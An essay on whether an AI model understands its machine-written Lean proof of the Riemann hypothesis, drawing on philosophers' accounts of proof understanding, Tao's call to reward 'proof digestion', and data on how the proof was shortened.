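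The exception is a plain cross, where the rectangles are as wide as the middle square and no other square can take its place. Then *y* = *x* and the area is *x*(*x* + 4*z*). Since *p* is prime, *x* must be 1, so there is only one such cross. Its arms have length (*p* − 1)/4, which is a whole number because *p* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The picture therefore also shows where the proof uses each of the theorem's assumptions.

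A proof checker would have no use for the picture, because the logical steps are the same with or without it.

### Three accounts of understanding a proof

In a passage that Gupta and Pruthi quote, Henri Poincaré wrote that most people want to know not only whether every step of a proof is correct, but also why the steps come "in one order rather than in another".

Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in 2008 that we think of understanding a proof as a collection of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can outline it, separate its key points from the routine ones, and explain why a step was natural to try. They can also say where the proof needs each assumption, and adapt it to related theorems. Checking Zagier's rule line by line may give a reader none of these abilities, but seeing the windmills gives them most.

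Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris argued in 2024 that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. Zagier's plan is to use one pairing to show that the number of triples is odd, which means that a different pairing must leave a triple unpaired. A reader who sees this knows the purpose of each step. The rule in the table may still seem mysterious, because it has its own plan, which is to keep the outline and change the middle. A person can therefore understand a proof as a whole without understanding one of its parts.

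In a 1994 essay quoted by Collas (2026), the mathematician William Thurston wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding." He was describing what mathematics is for, not how to recognise understanding in a machine. By his measure, Alpöge's release had achieved little until people learned something from it, even if Claude understood every line.

Insight can also come without a proof. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* describes how G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood spent years proving claims that Ramanujan had reached by an intuition they could not fully reconstruct. They did not trust the claims until they had proofs, but few people would say that Ramanujan didn't understand numbers.

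### Why following every step is not enough

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi make the same argument about proofs as about the falling dominoes. They imagine a system that treats each line of a proof as a state and each inference as a move to the next state. If we ask this system why there are infinitely many primes, it can trace the conclusion back, line by line, to the assumptions. Gupta and Pruthi say that this only verifies the proof and can't explain why Euclid thought of multiplying the primes together and adding 1.

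They are right that following the steps of a proof is not enough for understanding. Lean follows every step of the Riemann proof, and hardly anyone thinks that Lean understands it. But their argument covers only a system that just follows steps, and a language model may do more. Today's models readily produce outlines of proofs and reasons for the steps. A good outline of Zagier's proof would be weak evidence of understanding, because people have written about the windmills at length, so the test should use a proof that nobody has explained yet.

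### What would show that a model understands its proof

A correct proof used to be good evidence that the person who wrote it understood it, because writing it took thought. Hadari and Koberda point out that we can't presume this of a paper written by AI, even if it matches a human paper word for word. So we need other evidence, and the abilities Avigad associates with understanding suggest what to look for.

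GPT-4 had some of the abilities involved in understanding a proof. Wenda Li tested whether it knew where an assumption applied by asking which values of *k* Chebyshev's inequality covers, and it answered correctly. Its false proof of Fermat's little theorem counts against it on Hamami and Morris's account, because it followed the outline of the standard proof's plan without grasping its purpose. It kept the expansion but changed the power that makes the proof work. The worry about Claude is the reverse, that it might have a correct proof without a plan that anyone could state.

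A shorter proof would be one sign of understanding. Dehaye's figures show that the Riemann proof shrank quickly (Dehaye 2026, in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, Jay and McBurnett).

| Version | Made by | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | Alpöge, with Claude | 17.5 million lines of Lean |
| Trimmed original, 26 November | Lean users | 13.7 million lines |
| Readable edition | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | 478,000 lines |
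| Compact edition | Sernau and colleagues, with Claude | 113,000 lines |
| Written exposition | Michael Rubinstein, directing three AI systems | 265 pages |
| Written account | Jimmie Adriazola, with Claude | 73 pages |

Deleting unused code could not have shortened the proof this much. Jay reports that an early automatic search could remove only about 8% of it, and that the shortened version never compiled. Sernau's team had to find shorter ways to prove the same results, which takes some understanding of what the argument requires. It is unclear how much of that understanding was Claude's, because Sernau and his colleagues also worked on the new version.

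Length is also an imperfect measure of insight. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, and only the readable edition has a guide for human readers. Dehaye, who used to do research on the zeta function, says he still wouldn't call the new proof elegant. After the readable edition appeared, contributors made more than 2,000 changes, but the part of the code that the final theorem depends on shrank by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a bigger idea. He may be a harsh judge because he was working on a rival version, but such a small reduction suggests that editing alone won't produce a simple proof.

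Applying the idea to a new problem would be better evidence of understanding, because it requires separating the method from the theorem. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to versions of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although the result still depends on three published theorems. A person or a system had therefore worked out which parts of the argument were specific to the original problem, but this counts in favour of a model only if the model did that work.

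A third kind of evidence is teaching. Terence Tao described an independent test of this in an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians (Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*). In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but whose solutions they had never put online. Experts then refereed four AI systems' answers for correctness and quality of explanation. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave an answer that needed at most minor revisions. These models could write new proofs that specialists found acceptable to read, which goes well beyond producing code that compiles.

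But Tao finds the overall record mixed. He says AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the most interesting and novel ones. By Avigad's standard, this is a sign of missing understanding, because his list of abilities includes separating key points from routine ones. It could also be a habit of style, and a model that writes this way might still pick out the important step if asked.

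An examiner could test Claude's understanding of the Riemann proof more directly by weakening an assumption of an intermediate result, then asking which later steps would fail and whether another route could replace them. Lean could check the repairs. This test would be a harder version of asking what happens to Euclid's proof if we add 2 instead of 1. A system that had found its proof by trial and error, with no sense of what each part was for, should do badly at it.

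### Whether an unreadable proof does a proof's job

Some critics object to the Riemann proof whatever Claude understands. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, start from what proofs are for. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof should give people a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word.
2. It can do this only if people can follow it and share its ideas with one another.
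3. Nobody can follow millions of lines of machine-written code.
4. So the code does not do what a proof is supposed to do.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the checks, and dozens of people did. The Lean and Mathlib communities used several independently written checkers, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Relying on these checkers means trusting software, but readers of ordinary proofs also rely on trust. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians take results from outside their own field on trust, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

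On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. According to Torres, another expert had been reading it for months. Within hours of the posting, readers using AI models reported problems. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one step that was equivalent to the hypothesis, so the argument assumed what it was meant to prove. Only Alpöge's code gave people good reason to believe the theorem, although they could read Masullo's draft and could not read the code.

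Mathematicians have changed their standards before, as *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check more than a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof, but the theorem is now in the textbooks. The paper predicts that computers will take over more of the work of producing verified proofs.

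None of this answers the complaint that the code gives no insight. De Toffoli and Duede also say that proofs should give other mathematicians ideas to discuss and build on, and on 20 November the code contained very few. They have a good case that it was a poor proof for human purposes. But this doesn't show that Claude did not understand the proof, because an expert who explains nothing may still understand a subject very well.

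### Tao's call to reward digestion

In August, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Such a proof appeared three months later. Tao divides work on a proof into five stages: finding it, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and use it, and incorporating it into the field's textbooks. In the last stage, a result receives "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the most valuable and the hardest to speed up with AI.

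Mathematicians have mostly rewarded people for being first to find a proof. This worked reasonably well while proofs were scarce, because whoever solved a hard problem usually had to develop ideas that others could use. AI can now supply proofs without the ideas, so Tao wants the profession to give more credit for "proof digestion", which includes explaining proofs, refereeing them and rewriting them. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

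The Riemann proof can fairly be called "incomplete" by Tao's five stages. When he compared three results announced on 20 November, he ranked it last for how far people had digested them. But his rule is about what mathematicians should value. Even if a model understood a proof perfectly, the proof would still be incomplete in Tao's sense until people understood it too.

Tao also explains why a polished text may not be enough. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. AI can remove these traces. Authors can also describe their false starts, but Tao said in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) that current AI tools are "very opaque about their process". The false starts would help, but if Hamami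 and Morris are right, readers can manage without them by reconstructing a plan from the finished proof, as Spivak did when he found his windmills.

### Whether the explanation can come later

Buzzard limited his claim to "at the minute", and explanations have often followed proofs. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula built from roots solves equations of the fifth degree. His proof did not explain why some of these equations, such as *x*⁵ = 2, can be solved that way. Évariste Galois explained this by linking each equation to a group, a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions. The group's structure determines whether such a formula exists for the equation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

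Galois made his advance by introducing a new concept, not by tidying up Abel's proof. Alpöge seems to expect something similar for the Riemann hypothesis, since he thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If so, we should expect people and machines that are shortening the existing argument to reach the plateau Dehaye describes.

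There may be no simple explanation to find. The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could (Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*). A move found that way may be best only because thousands of alternatives turn out worse. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and the comparison is loose because the proof relies on theories that people built for their own reasons. The proof has also shrunk to less than a hundredth of its original length, so the theorem did not require most of that length, though nobody knows how short or clear the proof can get.

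AI is already helping with the explanations, and Rubinstein has followed his long exposition with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, but they are trying. Hundreds of people came to Jack Thorne's lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

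A clear text can also give readers a false sense of understanding. In the study by Collins and colleagues, some people gave wrong proofs full marks for correctness. The abilities Avigad describes are a useful test because they apply to people as well as to models. After reading an AI-written exposition, readers could close it and try to say which steps are central to the argument, where it uses each assumption and what it would take to adapt it. Adriazola's account at least lists the steps taken on trust, so readers know which parts lack an explanation.
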